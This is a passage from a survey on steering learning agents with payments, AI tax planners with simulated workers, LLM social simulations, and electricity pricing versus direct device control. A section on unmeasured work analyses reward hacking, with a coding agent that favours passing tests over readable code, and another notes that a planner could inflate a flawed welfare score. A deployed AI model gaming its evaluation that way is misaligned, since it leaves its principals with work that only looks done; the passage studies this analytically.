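Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that adding payments that shrink to zero isn't always enough either. Their own scheme pays enough to make investing worthwhile even in bad conditions, which in this example means more than 4 per player per round. Informative signals could make steering more expensive, because without them the players would know only the average loss of 1, and a payment slightly above 1 should probably be enough.

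Information can speed up learning by a constant factor. If the steerer commits to a signalling rule and the players work out their best responses before the repeated game begins, they start closer to the target, but the steerer still has to keep paying them.

### When the steerer does not know the agents

No-regret learning may be a poor model of people, who tend to give too much weight to recent experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and rewards. The steerer knows the payoffs but not the learning rule, which is one of a finite list of candidates. The steerer can practise on simulations of every candidate but gets only one attempt with the real agents.

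In one test, two agents learned to play a stag hunt over 500 steps. The steerer knew that their average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, but not which. The table shows how often each strategy brought the agents very close to the best outcome, and the total payments.

| Steerer's strategy | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
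| Designed for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Updates its estimate while steering | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

Overestimating how fast the agents learn is riskier than underestimating it. The strategy that updates its estimate costs about a quarter less with fast learners, but with slow learners it fails more often than the strategy designed for them. A steerer who cares mainly about reaching the target should therefore assume slow learning and accept the higher cost.

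Huang and colleagues also simulated ten "avaricious" agents, some of which learned more slowly when payments were high and could therefore collect them for longer. Payments below a certain threshold don't reveal which agents do this, because all the agents respond to them in the same way. A planned series of test payments identified nearly all the types within 30 steps, whereas randomly varied payments took more than 300. The random approach was adapted from *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024), which estimates a learning rule from a few observations and then adjusts the incentives. In its experiments, this method stabilised learners that would otherwise have cycled or behaved chaotically.

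*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that a steerer who doesn't know the payoffs can learn their relative values to any desired precision by paying no-regret learners and observing how they behave. For example, an agent's behaviour can show how much it prefers hare to stag, but not how much it enjoys hunting overall.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a method that needs fewer rounds. Suppose an agent would lose some unknown amount between 0 and 1 by choosing stag. The steerer offers 0.25 for stag over one series of rounds and 0.75 over another. If the agent chooses stag at least three quarters of the time in a series, the loss can't be much above that offer, and if it chooses stag at most a quarter of the time, the loss can't be much below it. At least one series always gives a clear answer, which shrinks the range of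 possible losses by at least a sixth. The steerer then repeats the test with offers closer together.

With several agents, the steerer must also keep the other agents' actions fixed during each test. Yorulmaz and Başar do this by offering each of them 2 per round for a specified action, although the game itself pays at most 1. The number of rounds grows with the number of possible combinations of actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and learning their payoffs to within 0.1 could take on the order of 100 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. That might be possible for programs trading thousands of times a second, but not for households. For large populations, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) models the population as a whole instead of a small, finite set of agents.

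Yorulmaz and Başar's full algorithm learns the payoffs, computes the best equilibrium for the steerer and steers the agents to it. It works even in games with several stages where the steerer sees only the moves made. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether a steerer could find the best target while steering in such games. The gap from the target shrinks roughly like *T*^(−1/4), and average payments shrink roughly like *T*^(−1/8).

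This result depends on the strong assumption that the agents carry nothing they learn from one test to the next. The steerer labels each test as a new context, and the agents must learn separately in each one. A program might be built that way, but a person who had just been paid 2 per round would probably remember it when the next offer was 0.25.

A steerer who can charge agents as well as pay them has more options. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents incentives for a steerer who is still learning what the agents want. These incentives lead to the best result for the group, with payments and charges that exactly cancel. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues assume that the agents respond to each incentive by playing the equilibrium, so the steerer doesn't have to wait for them to learn it.

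### Accidents, bluffs and side deals

Monderer and Tennenholtz's steerer has no power except its reliability, because its promises work only if agents believe them. Learners respond to the payments they receive, so they don't need to believe a promise, but the steerer must have the money to pay them. In the stag hunt, the steerer could owe up to 8,000 over a million rounds with a promise of 4, and up to 62,000 with a promise of 3.1.

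The steerer also has to pay when hunters make mistakes, and the mistakes may never stop. If each hunter hunts hare by mistake in 5% of rounds, one of them will hunt stag alone in 9.5% of rounds. With a promise of 4, the steerer then pays an average of 0.38 per round.

Some private information makes steering impossible, however much the steerer pays. Suppose an agent is in one of two situations that the steerer can't tell apart. In the first, action U pays 0 and D pays 7, and the steerer wants U. In the second, U pays 5 and D pays 4, and the steerer wants D. The same payments must work in both situations, but the first requires paying at least 7 more for U than for D, and the second requires paying at least 1 more for D than for U. Monderer and Tennenholtz use a conflict like this to show that, with hidden information, payments can't bring about some outcomes even when those outcomes are equilibria.

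Agents may also anticipate how the steerer will respond. In Yorulmaz and Başar's tests, an agent that would gain by accepting 0.75 could refuse it to make the steerer overestimate how much the agent needs. Refusing raises the agent's regret, so the theorems rule it out, but the agent's owner might still accept a short-term loss to get better offers later. People already do something similar. *A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2019) reports that electricity customers can profit by inflating the baseline that companies use to measure their savings.

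Agents can also make side deals, and large promises make these more tempting. If the two agents from the machine example use different machines, they earn 6 + 4 = 10 in total. If both choose the fast one, they earn 3 each and the first also collects the promised 10, for a total of 16. The first can then pay the second 2 for joining it, and both earn more than they would on separate machines. The steerer could prevent this by promising only slightly more than 1 to the first agent and slightly more than 4 to the second. These promises still make the separate machines the best choices, and the pair would earn less by colluding.

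Zhang and colleagues' rule can create the same temptation in a larger group. If one of ten agents departs from the target, the other nine each receive an extra 1. If the departure does them little harm, they can pay the tenth agent to depart and still profit. A steerer who knew the exact payoffs could offer less insurance, which would make such a deal less profitable. That is a reason to learn the payoffs, even though the rule works without them.

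*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies owners who let their learning agents pay one another. It calls a game stable if no owner gains by introducing such payments when nobody else does. Before offering payments of their own, someone steering the agents could apply this test to the game with those promised payments included.

Monderer and Tennenholtz leave open what happens when several steerers want different outcomes. Suppose one steerer promises 4 to anyone who hunts stag alone, and a rival promises 1.1 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Either promise would cost nothing by itself. Together, the promises make each hunter want to do the opposite of the other. One hunts stag and the other hare, neither steerer gets the outcome it wanted, and both pay every round.

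## A planner that sets taxes for simulated workers

Zhang and colleagues' steerer chose an outcome and then paid agents to reach it. A government setting an income tax usually can't say how many hours each person should work. It announces one public tax schedule, lets people decide how much to work, and revises the schedule after seeing what they earn. Since 2020, researchers have built two well-known programs that run this loop with an AI planner and simulated workers.

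### The planner's problem and the worker's

A tax schedule sets a marginal rate for each income bracket. The marginal rate is the share of the next dollar earned that goes to tax. If the rate is 10% up to $40,000 and 30% above that, someone earning $50,000 pays $4,000 + $3,000 = $7,000.

In the formulation that Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *LLM Economist*, worker *i* has a fixed skill *sᵢ*, works *lᵢ* hours and earns *zᵢ* = *sᵢ* × *lᵢ*. The worker pays the tax *T*(*zᵢ*) and receives *R*, an equal share of all the tax collected. That leaves *cᵢ* = *zᵢ* − *T*(*zᵢ*) + *R* to spend. The worker chooses hours to maximise

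*uᵢ* = (*cᵢ*^(1−*η*) − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *ψ* × *lᵢ*^*δ*,

where *η* determines how quickly extra money loses its value, and *ψ* and *δ* determine how unpleasant long hours are. The planner chooses the schedule to maximise total welfare,

*W* = Σ *uᵢ*/*zᵢ*.

Dividing by income gives more weight to the poor. The problem has two levels because the planner can't choose the workers' hours. The planner has to compare tax schedules by what happens after the workers have adapted to each one.

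### Why past behaviour misleads the planner

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, and working *l* hours a week is as bad as losing 0.2 × *l*² dollars. Ignoring the rebate, the worker does best by working 50 × (1 − *τ*) hours a week at a flat tax rate *τ*.

| Tax rate | Hours | Weekly income | Tax expected if hours stay at 40 | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | $800 | $160 | $160 |
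| 30% | 35 | $700 | $240 | $210 |
| 40% | 30 | $600 | $320 | $240 |

A planner that assumes a 40-hour week overestimates the revenue from a 40% tax rate by a third. A more careful planner would notice that workers work five fewer hours for each ten-point rise in the rate. It would predict that a 50% rate would lead to a 25-hour week and bring in $250 in tax, the most any rate could raise.

That forecast can also be wrong. Suppose an adviser offers to shelter the worker's whole income from tax for $350 a week. A worker who accepts will work 50 hours and be left with 1,000 − 350 − 500 = $150 after the fee and the cost of effort. A worker who pays the tax is left with $180 at a 40% rate but only $125 at 50%. So at 50% the worker hires the adviser, and the planner collects nothing. The earlier data didn't show this response because the adviser wasn't worth the fee at lower rates.

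Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes a version in which people notice that policymakers are behaving differently, revise their expectations and stop responding as they used to. It also cites an exception for changes so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. Small steps are safer, but the worker in the example switches at a rate of about 45%, so even a one-point rise could be enough to trigger the switch.

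The size of the response matters a great deal for the tax that theory recommends. Economists measure it by the elasticity *e*, the percentage by which income rises when workers keep 1% more of each extra dollar. A formula that Emmanuel Saez published in 2001 sets the marginal rate at

(1 − *G*)/(1 − *G* + *αe*),

where *G* is the weight the planner gives to people above that income and *α* describes how incomes are distributed around it. *Income Taxes, Gross Hourly Wages, and the Anatomy of Behavioral Responses* (2025) estimates an elasticity of 0.5 for annual earnings from a Danish tax reform of 1987. An earlier study of the same reform found 0.1 for labour income. If *G* is 0.5 and *α* is 2, the formula recommends a rate of 33% with the first estimate and 71% with the second.

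### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, a project that researchers at the software company Salesforce led from 2020 to 2022, tried to avoid the problem by letting the workers learn again whenever the taxes changed. The workers were small neural networks, not language models. They gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for money. Both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error. The planner had to set the same rates and brackets for everyone (*The AI Economist*, 2020).

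If the planner and the workers learn at the same time, each changes the problem the other is trying to solve. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) therefore exposed the workers to random taxes before the planner began to optimise. In a simple economy where 100 workers each made one choice and did not affect each other, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as Saez's formula. In the house-building world, it beat the formula on income-weighted utility by over 8% with four workers and 2% with ten. On the product of equality and productivity, the gains were over 12% and 8.6%.

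The formula did worse there partly because it ignores how workers affect each other. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled builder paid it. But the builder then bought less wood and stone, so the two least skilled workers also earned less. The usual method of estimating the elasticity from the workers' incomes and taxes gave 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best with a value of about 3. With the same *G* and *α* as before, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 22%, and raising it to 3 lowers the rate to 8%.

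High-earning workers also learned to lower their taxes by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others, which moved more of it into brackets with low rates. The planner's tax schedule still performed better than the others.

Zheng and colleagues write that their method doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, because the workers adapt along with the policy. This is true only of responses the simulation allows. For example, a simulation without tax advisers can't show that a higher rate would lead people to consult one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar objection and adds that the ranking of the schedules depends on how one measures welfare. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready to be used in real policy.

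### The LLM Economist

Karten and colleagues replaced the neural networks with language models that read about the economy and answer in text. In the main experiments, the planner and 100 workers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each worker had a skill level drawn from US census data and a persona, which was a short biography with opinions about tax. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punish success, and another was a 45-year-old teacher who considered taxes a civic duty. Workers could choose to work from 0 to 100 hours a week.

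The planner received as input the distributions of income and utility, the recent average of total welfare and the best tax schedules found so far. Each tax year, it could move the rate in each of the seven US federal brackets by up to 20 points. A tax year lasted 128 steps because the workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a change. When a year lasted only 8 steps, the planner reached 62% of the best welfare found, compared with 90% when it lasted 128.

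In the seven-bracket test, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the 2024 US federal rates, while a schedule that Karten and colleagues label "Saez" raised it by 114%. The "Saez" schedule also beat the planner's in a simpler test with three brackets, although Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions. But the seven-bracket "Saez" schedule came from trying out changes to the planner's own schedule and keeping the best, so its higher score mainly shows that the planner had stopped searching too early.

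The 93% figure is hard to interpret because it's unclear how much of the welfare gain came from redistribution and how much from workers being satisfied with their taxes. In this test, each worker also judged whether its taxes were acceptable, and lost a fixed amount of utility if they weren't. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that getting one bracket wrong would halve a worker's utility. A schedule that satisfied everyone could therefore come close to doubling welfare without making anybody richer.

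Another weakness of the formula for *W* is that it divides by the income workers choose to earn. Suppose everyone is like the $20-an-hour worker, there are no advisers, and the planner returns all the tax. With no tax, each person works 50 hours and has a utility of 500, which counts as 500/1,000 = 0.5. At a rate of 80%, each works 10 hours and has a utility of 180, which counts as 180/200 = 0.9. The score almost doubles even though everyone is worse off. This probably didn't drive the published result, since incomes before tax stayed stable, but a planner that searched for longer might find this way to raise the score.

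The workers' prompts also guided their decisions. In one sample prompt, the worker reads that cutting its hours reduced its utility, so it must increase them. Workers with such prompts are partly following a search procedure, so their adjustment is weak evidence of how an agent without this guidance would respond to a tax.

In another variant, the workers elected a planner every year. This did not protect the minority when there were only three workers. Two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

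### Work that the incentive doesn't measure

An income tax discourages work that the planner can measure. A bonus encourages that work, but it can do harm if the agent also has work that nobody measures. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses this problem. Its result depends on tasks competing for the agent's effort, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains to mean that effort on one task makes further effort on another harder. In an example from the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, a manager whose pay depends on short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health.

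One remedy is to weaken the bonus. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the principal has a good measure of some of the work and the agent responds strongly to pay. The other remedy is to separate the tasks, so that one agent does the measurable work for a strong reward and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI agents and proves that an agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out, provided the evaluation influences it at all and its effort is limited. For example, a coding agent might divide 10 units of effort between passing tests, which earns a score, and writing readable code, which doesn't. The principal values both equally, each at the square root of the effort spent on it.

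| Weight the agent gives to the score, rather than to the principal's aims | Effort on tests | Effort on readability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |

In this example, a weaker incentive is always better because the agent spends all 10 units with or without a bonus. An agent that would do very little without a bonus might need one, and the principal would then have to accept some neglect of the unmeasured work.

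Separating the tasks should be easier with software than with employees, since starting a second agent costs little. Separation may not help much, though, if the agent that checks readability runs on a model whose training rewarded only passing tests. Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation gets harder as agents gain tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the checks will cover a shrinking share of the possible interactions.

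### What simulated workers can stand in for

The workers in the LLM Economist could represent taxpayers or AI agents that somebody plans to deploy. They are doubtful stand-ins for people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares simulated answers about social and moral attitudes with those of real people, in results that use the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, simulations scored 0.09 with short personas and 0.27 with long interviews. When the real people answered again two weeks later, they scored 0.62 against their own first answers.

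Even realistic answers wouldn't be enough for a planner, which also needs accurate predictions of how answers change when the policy does. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the effects of the interventions were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made these errors worse.

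More encouragingly, Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, cites a study in which language models forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects but tended to be too large. Some successes may occur because the model remembers the experiment. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model recognised one published experiment in all 20 attempts.

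*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares models with people in a field experiment on jobs and wages. The language models did not reproduce human inattention. Real workers may overlook a small tax change that a simulated worker reads in its prompt and acts on at once.

Deployed AI agents don't have to resemble people. If they run on the same model as the simulated workers, with the same prompts and tools, the simulation tests them directly, but its results may not carry over to agents that differ slightly. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a cooperation game the same persona in different formats, such as a paragraph or a table. The format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only 1 point.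 The researchers want the strictest checks for simulations that evaluate policies.

Changing the policy can also change the simulated person. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that a model fills in missing details about a person from everything in its prompt, including the policy. It might imagine a worker facing a 60% tax rate as richer or more left-wing than the same worker facing 20%, and the planner would then be comparing two different populations. Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated people about things the policy could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. If the answers differ between policies, adding relevant details to their descriptions often reduces the problem.

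*Position* (2026), which discusses the LLM Economist, describes such simulations as useful for generating and stress-testing hypotheses alongside other methods. They can expose a tax year that is too short or a welfare formula that rewards the wrong thing. They are much less reliable for predicting how strongly deployed agents will respond. The simulated workers keep the same skills and personas and can only change their hours, whereas the owner of a deployed agent can respond to a new tax by rewriting the agent's instructions, giving it another tool or moving it to a network with lower charges.

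## Electricity prices and direct switching of household devices

Electricity companies have sent price signals to real households and have also tried switching household devices directly. They do both because supply must match demand at every moment and because local equipment can carry only so much power. The last transformer before the home often serves fewer than a dozen homes. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) points out that a home car charger can draw up to ten times as much power as a typical household device, so a few cars charging together can overload the transformer.

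The most common price signal is a time-of-use tariff, which charges more during peak hours, usually in the evening, than during the rest of the day. By September 2019, American utilities offered car owners more than fifty of these tariffs, according to *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021). The owner enters the start of the cheap hours in the car's app, and charging begins at that time every night. A thermostat can follow a price that changes more often if its owner has set how much discomfort they will accept for a given saving. When the price rises, the thermostat lets the room cool by a degree or two.

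For direct switching, the utility installs a controller in the home or connects to the device over the internet. It can then turn off the water heater, lower the thermostat or postpone the car's charging. In managed charging, the driver enters a departure time and the utility's software picks the charging hours. These are commands to the device, although the household agreed to them beforehand and can usually override them.

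### The knowledge in a price

The best-known argument for prices is that they make use of knowledge no central office has. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the facts a good plan depends on are scattered among many people, and that many of those facts concern a particular time and place. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, existing users should use less of it. They don't need to know which has happened, because the higher price is reason enough, and each user knows best where to economise.

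A utility doesn't know that one household is away, another has a newborn baby and a third has to drive to the airport at five in the morning. A high evening price lets each household decide what to give up.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) disputes that prices are better in general. In principle, the centre needs the same information to choose the right price as to choose the right quantity, so it can't expect to need less knowledge when it sets a price for agents instead of commanding them. Prices have an advantage later, when agents can respond to circumstances the centre did not foresee. That freedom can also do harm. If a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights, offering a price for aircraft would get flights cheaply, but too few might turn up.

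### When a price beats an order

Weitzman worked out when this freedom is worth having. Let *q* be the amount of power a household gives up at the peak. Giving it up costs the household *C*(*q*) in discomfort and delay and benefits the grid by *B*(*q*). The household's marginal cost, the cost of giving up one more unit, differs from the planner's estimate by a random amount *α* with mean zero and variance *σ*². *C*″ is how fast the marginal cost rises with *q*. *B*″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes, which is negative because each further unit helps the grid less.

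The planner can order the quantity at which the expected marginal cost equals the expected marginal benefit, or offer that common value as a price per unit. Under the order, the household gives up the same amount whatever *α* turns out to be. Under the price, it stops where its true marginal cost equals the price, so it departs from the planned quantity by −*α*/*C*″. This has two effects:

- The household gains *α*²/(2*C*″) from being free to adjust.
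- The grid loses −*B*″*α*²/(2*C*″²), because it gets more or less relief than planned.

Averaging over *α* and subtracting the loss from the gain gives the advantage of the price:

Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²).

Suppose *σ*² is 4, *C*″ is 2, and giving up power turns out to cost the household 2 more per unit than the planner expected. Under a price, the household gives up one unit less and gains 1. If *B*″ is −1, the grid loses 0.5, so the price is better than direct switching by 0.5. If *B*″ is −5, the grid loses 2.5, so the price is worse by 1.5. The results are the same if the cost is 2 lower than expected, so Δ is 0.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

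A hard capacity limit makes *B*″ strongly negative. Each unit of relief is very valuable until the load fits the transformer, and almost worthless after that. If the planner sets a price and misjudges the response even slightly, either the transformer is overloaded or households put up with cold rooms unnecessarily. An order fixes the total, which is what matters here. When each unit of relief is worth about the same regardless of the total, the planner can offer that value as the price.

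Having many households strengthens the case for prices if their surprises are independent, because one household's shortfall can offset another's excess. Weitzman's formula for *n* similar producers multiplies the grid's loss by *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their costs. With ten households and a *B*″ of −5, the price is better by 0.75 if the costs are independent and worse by 1.5 if they are perfectly correlated. The two methods tie at a correlation of one third. On a freezing evening, giving up heat becomes costlier for every household at once, when the grid most needs demand to fall. Weitzman shows that this correlation between costs and benefits also favours quantities.

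This assumes that the price stays fixed for a while. If the planner could adjust it continually and everyone responded immediately, the planner would have to choose between prices and quantities for other reasons.

### Devices that bid every five minutes

The Olympic Peninsula demonstration ran in the American Northwest in 2006 and 2007 and included 112 homes, as well as commercial buildings, municipal water pumps and backup generators (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007, *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*). Some of the homes bought power in a local market that set a new price every five minutes, and software placed bids for their thermostats and water heaters.

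A thermostat's bid for heating started from the recent average price and rose as the room fell further below the temperature its owner wanted. How steeply it rose depended on how much prices had been varying and on the owner's choice between comfort and savings. Suppose the average price is 5 cents and each thermostat adds 2 cents for every degree below 20°C. The thermostat in a home at 20°C bids 5 cents, and the one in a home at 18°C bids 9. If the market price is 8 cents, the heating runs in the colder home and stays off in the warmer one. As the warmer home cools, its bid rises, and its heating turns on once the bid reaches the market price.

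The market thus staggers the devices without a timetable. Every home faces the same price, but homes respond differently because their rooms are at different temperatures. The bids also show how much demand there will be at each price, so the market can set a price that keeps demand within the local line's capacity. A utility that publishes a tariff months ahead has to estimate that demand without bids.

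The network cut peak load by about 15% over the year, according to *GridWise Demonstration Project Fast Facts* (2007). Chassin and Kiesling (2008), in *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control*, say that such a system can match or beat centralised control by a utility. The trial is weak evidence for this claim because it compared homes on different tariffs and had no group whose devices the utility switched directly.

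### Who has to act

A later Canadian experiment shows how much the automation may have contributed. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) followed about 600 households that had joined one of three programmes. Over 17 months, each household received three or four "peak events" a month, on dates chosen at random for that household. It earned 1 to 6 Canadian dollars if it cut its consumption by at least 10% for three hours.

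| Programme | Who makes the cut | Invited households that joined | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The utility switches the devices, and the household can override it | 42% | 26.3% |
| Tech | The household, using a phone app that controls the same kinds of device | 48% | 4.8% |
| Manual | The household, by hand | 59% | 5.3% |

The Central and Tech households had the same equipment and could earn the same rewards, but in Central households the utility switched devices by default. On event days when nobody in the household opened the app, Central households cut their consumption by about 22%, compared with 2% for Tech households. Doubling the top reward had no detectable effect. Central households overrode the utility for only 4% of devices.

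More households turned down the Central programme than the Manual one, but not enough to cancel its advantage. Even if we count those that declined as cutting nothing, the average cut across all invited households is about 11% for Central and 3% for Manual. But all of them had already downloaded the utility's app, so they were probably more interested in their electricity use than most households.

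All three programmes in this experiment paid people to respond, so it isn't good evidence against using prices. The weak point was relying on a person to notice the event and decide that a dollar or two was worth the trouble. The Olympic Peninsula thermostats responded to prices automatically, and the Canadian experiment had no group with such devices.

Direct switching also synchronised household devices. When an event ended, the water heaters, thermostats and car chargers all came back on, and the Central households' consumption jumped well above its usual level. Because the event dates were random, few households did this at the same time. A utility that switched everyone off together would face a new peak three hours later.

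### Cheap hours and a new peak

In a field experiment in the Canadian province of Alberta, Bailey and colleagues directly compared pricing with managed charging. They recruited 202 electric cars, monitored them for several months and randomly assigned them to three groups in July 2023. The 62 cars in the control group carried on as before. The owners of 70 cars received 3.5 Canadian cents for every kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 pm and 6 am or between 10 am and 2 pm, a discount of about 19%. The owners of the other 70 received the same rate for all home charging but let software choose the hours. They could override the software by pressing "Charge Now", but then lost that day's reward.

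Electric cars were too sparse in the area to strain real transformers. The researchers therefore put the cars into groups of about ten and treated each group as if it shared a transformer whose capacity changed randomly each day. Under managed charging, the cars in each group took turns charging to stay under the limit wherever possible. The overloads in the table are the amounts by which demand exceeded capacity.

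| Change after July 2023 | Time-of-use price | Managed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Home charging in peak hours | −48% | −11%* |
| Home charging in off-peak hours | +54% | +13%* |
| Overloads in peak hours | −70% | −66% |
| Overloads in off-peak hours | +133% | −20%* |
| Highest demand on a transformer, compared with the control group | +24% | −17% |

*Could be due to chance.

The price moved charging out of the evening, as intended. But the cars then started charging together at 10 p.m., and the overloads in the hours that followed were larger than the evening ones had been. Over peak and off-peak hours combined, the price left total overload roughly unchanged, while managed charging cut it by nearly half.

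Suppose eight cars share a transformer, and each needs three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts (kW) before morning. If all of them start at 10 p.m., they draw 56 kW until 1 a.m. and nothing for the rest of the night. If they charge three at a time, with some pausing partway, all eight are full by 6 a.m. and the load never exceeds 21 kW. But electricity costs the same at every hour after 10 p.m., so owners save nothing by waiting. Drivers on such tariffs generally schedule their charging for soon after the expensive hours end, according to Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026).

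Bailey and colleagues describe the effect with an older formula for the capacity a transformer needs:

capacity = Σ (*q̄ᵢ* + *λKᵢσᵢ*),

where *q̄ᵢ* is household *i*'s average demand at the peak, *σᵢ* is how much that demand varies, *Kᵢ* is how closely its swings coincide with the group's, and *λ* is a safety margin. A car charger raises *σᵢ* under any tariff. The time-of-use price also raises *Kᵢ*, much as a shared prompt can make copies of a language model all ask for the same resource, while taking turns lowers it.

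The results fit Weitzman's analysis well. Across a whole province, an extra kilowatt in the evening costs slightly more to generate, and pricing moved far more charging out of those hours than managed charging did. At the transformer, where load is limited, controlling the quantity of charging worked better. A transformer can carry up to twice its rated load for a short time, but frequent overloading wears it out early.

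Owners overrode only 44 of 5,743 managed charging sessions at home, or fewer than 1%. But 20 of the 70 managed cars dropped out of the programme, compared with nine in the price group and three in the control group. Nine of the 20 lost their connection because of a password problem with Tesla's system, which the managed group's software triggered more often. Some of those owners may not have reconnected because they didn't much like the programme. When the researchers used data from control cars to fill the gaps left by the dropouts, the reduction in peak overloads shrank by about a seventh, and the difference from the price group in off-peak hours barely changed.

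Bailey and colleagues expect the new peak to be larger elsewhere, because their discount was small. In Ontario, for example, the gap between peak and off-peak prices is 22 Canadian cents. Their prediction may be right, but the peak-event experiment found no extra response to higher rewards. If drivers mainly react to some hours being cheaper, whatever the size of the discount, a larger gap would increase the new peak less than expected.

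### Spreading the response

One remedy is to give different homes different cheap hours. If four of the eight cars had a low price from ten until two and the other four from two until six, the highest load would fall from 56 kW to 28 kW. For direct switching, Bailey and colleagues suggest that the utility could stagger when events begin or end, or turn devices down only partway, though they did not test either idea.

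A more exact remedy is a price that depends on place as well as time. Each transformer would have its own price, which would rise only when that transformer was close to its limit. Passing on the hourly wholesale price would probably make things worse, because all the cars would charge in the few cheapest hours. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, doubt that local real-time prices are politically feasible, since neighbours would pay different amounts for the same electricity. They also note the lack of evidence on how households would respond. The Olympic Peninsula market is encouraging on that point, but it was small and its participants had volunteered.

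Rapson and Shaffer (2025), in *Smooth Operator?*, recommend tariffs based on demand, as well as managed charging. Under such a tariff, a household might pay according to the highest power it draws, or subscribe to a cap and pay more for a higher one. This could work well for the eight cars. Each owner would have a reason to charge slowly, at about 2.6 kW over the whole night, and the total would be 21 kW even if everyone started at ten. No car would need information about the others. But the tariff also penalises a household for drawing a lot of power when the transformer has spare capacity.

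Managed charging has the strongest evidence that it works for those who take part, but getting people to join is difficult. Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues report in *AI in Charge* that a large tariff under which an AI system schedules the charging cut household demand in peak hours by 42%.

The Alberta researchers found their 202 cars by advertising in an area with over 600,000 customers. Burlig and colleagues instead took nearly all the known electric-car households of one Californian utility, 12,174 in total, and randomly assigned them to different offers. Without payment, 1.0% of households joined a managed charging programme, compared with 4.6% when offered $40 a month, about 15% of a typical bill. About a fifth of those who joined never let the software manage a charging session but still collected the money. The offers had no meaningful effect on when households as a whole used electricity.

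Burlig and colleagues offered some households a steeper time-of-use tariff, 5 cents higher in peak hours and 5 cents lower in off-peak hours. Only 3–4% signed up, and consumption did not measurably change. These households already had time-of-use prices, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of introducing them for the first time.

A utility needs more participants as more households get fast chargers. Burlig and colleagues estimated the effect of enrollment on 173 local power lines, assuming that everyone who joined let the software manage their charging. If 5% of households got a new fast charger, enrolling 4.6% of them would prevent overloads on 56% of the lines. If a quarter of households got one, the same enrollment rate would prevent overloads on only 9%.

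Burlig and colleagues suggest that regulators could require owners to register fast chargers. Utilities often don't know which homes have one, so they can only send out invitations. With a register, they could enrol every charger by default and let owners opt out. Most of the households that ignored the Californian offers might then stay in managed charging, because opting out takes effort, as joining did.

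## Human operators and robot swarms: placing a beacon or selecting robots

An operator directing a hundred moving robots has a harder job than a utility switching thousands of car chargers from one office. A charger stays in place and only has to be on or off, but the right order for one robot depends on where the others are. Designers therefore let the robots coordinate among themselves and give the operator ways to influence the group.

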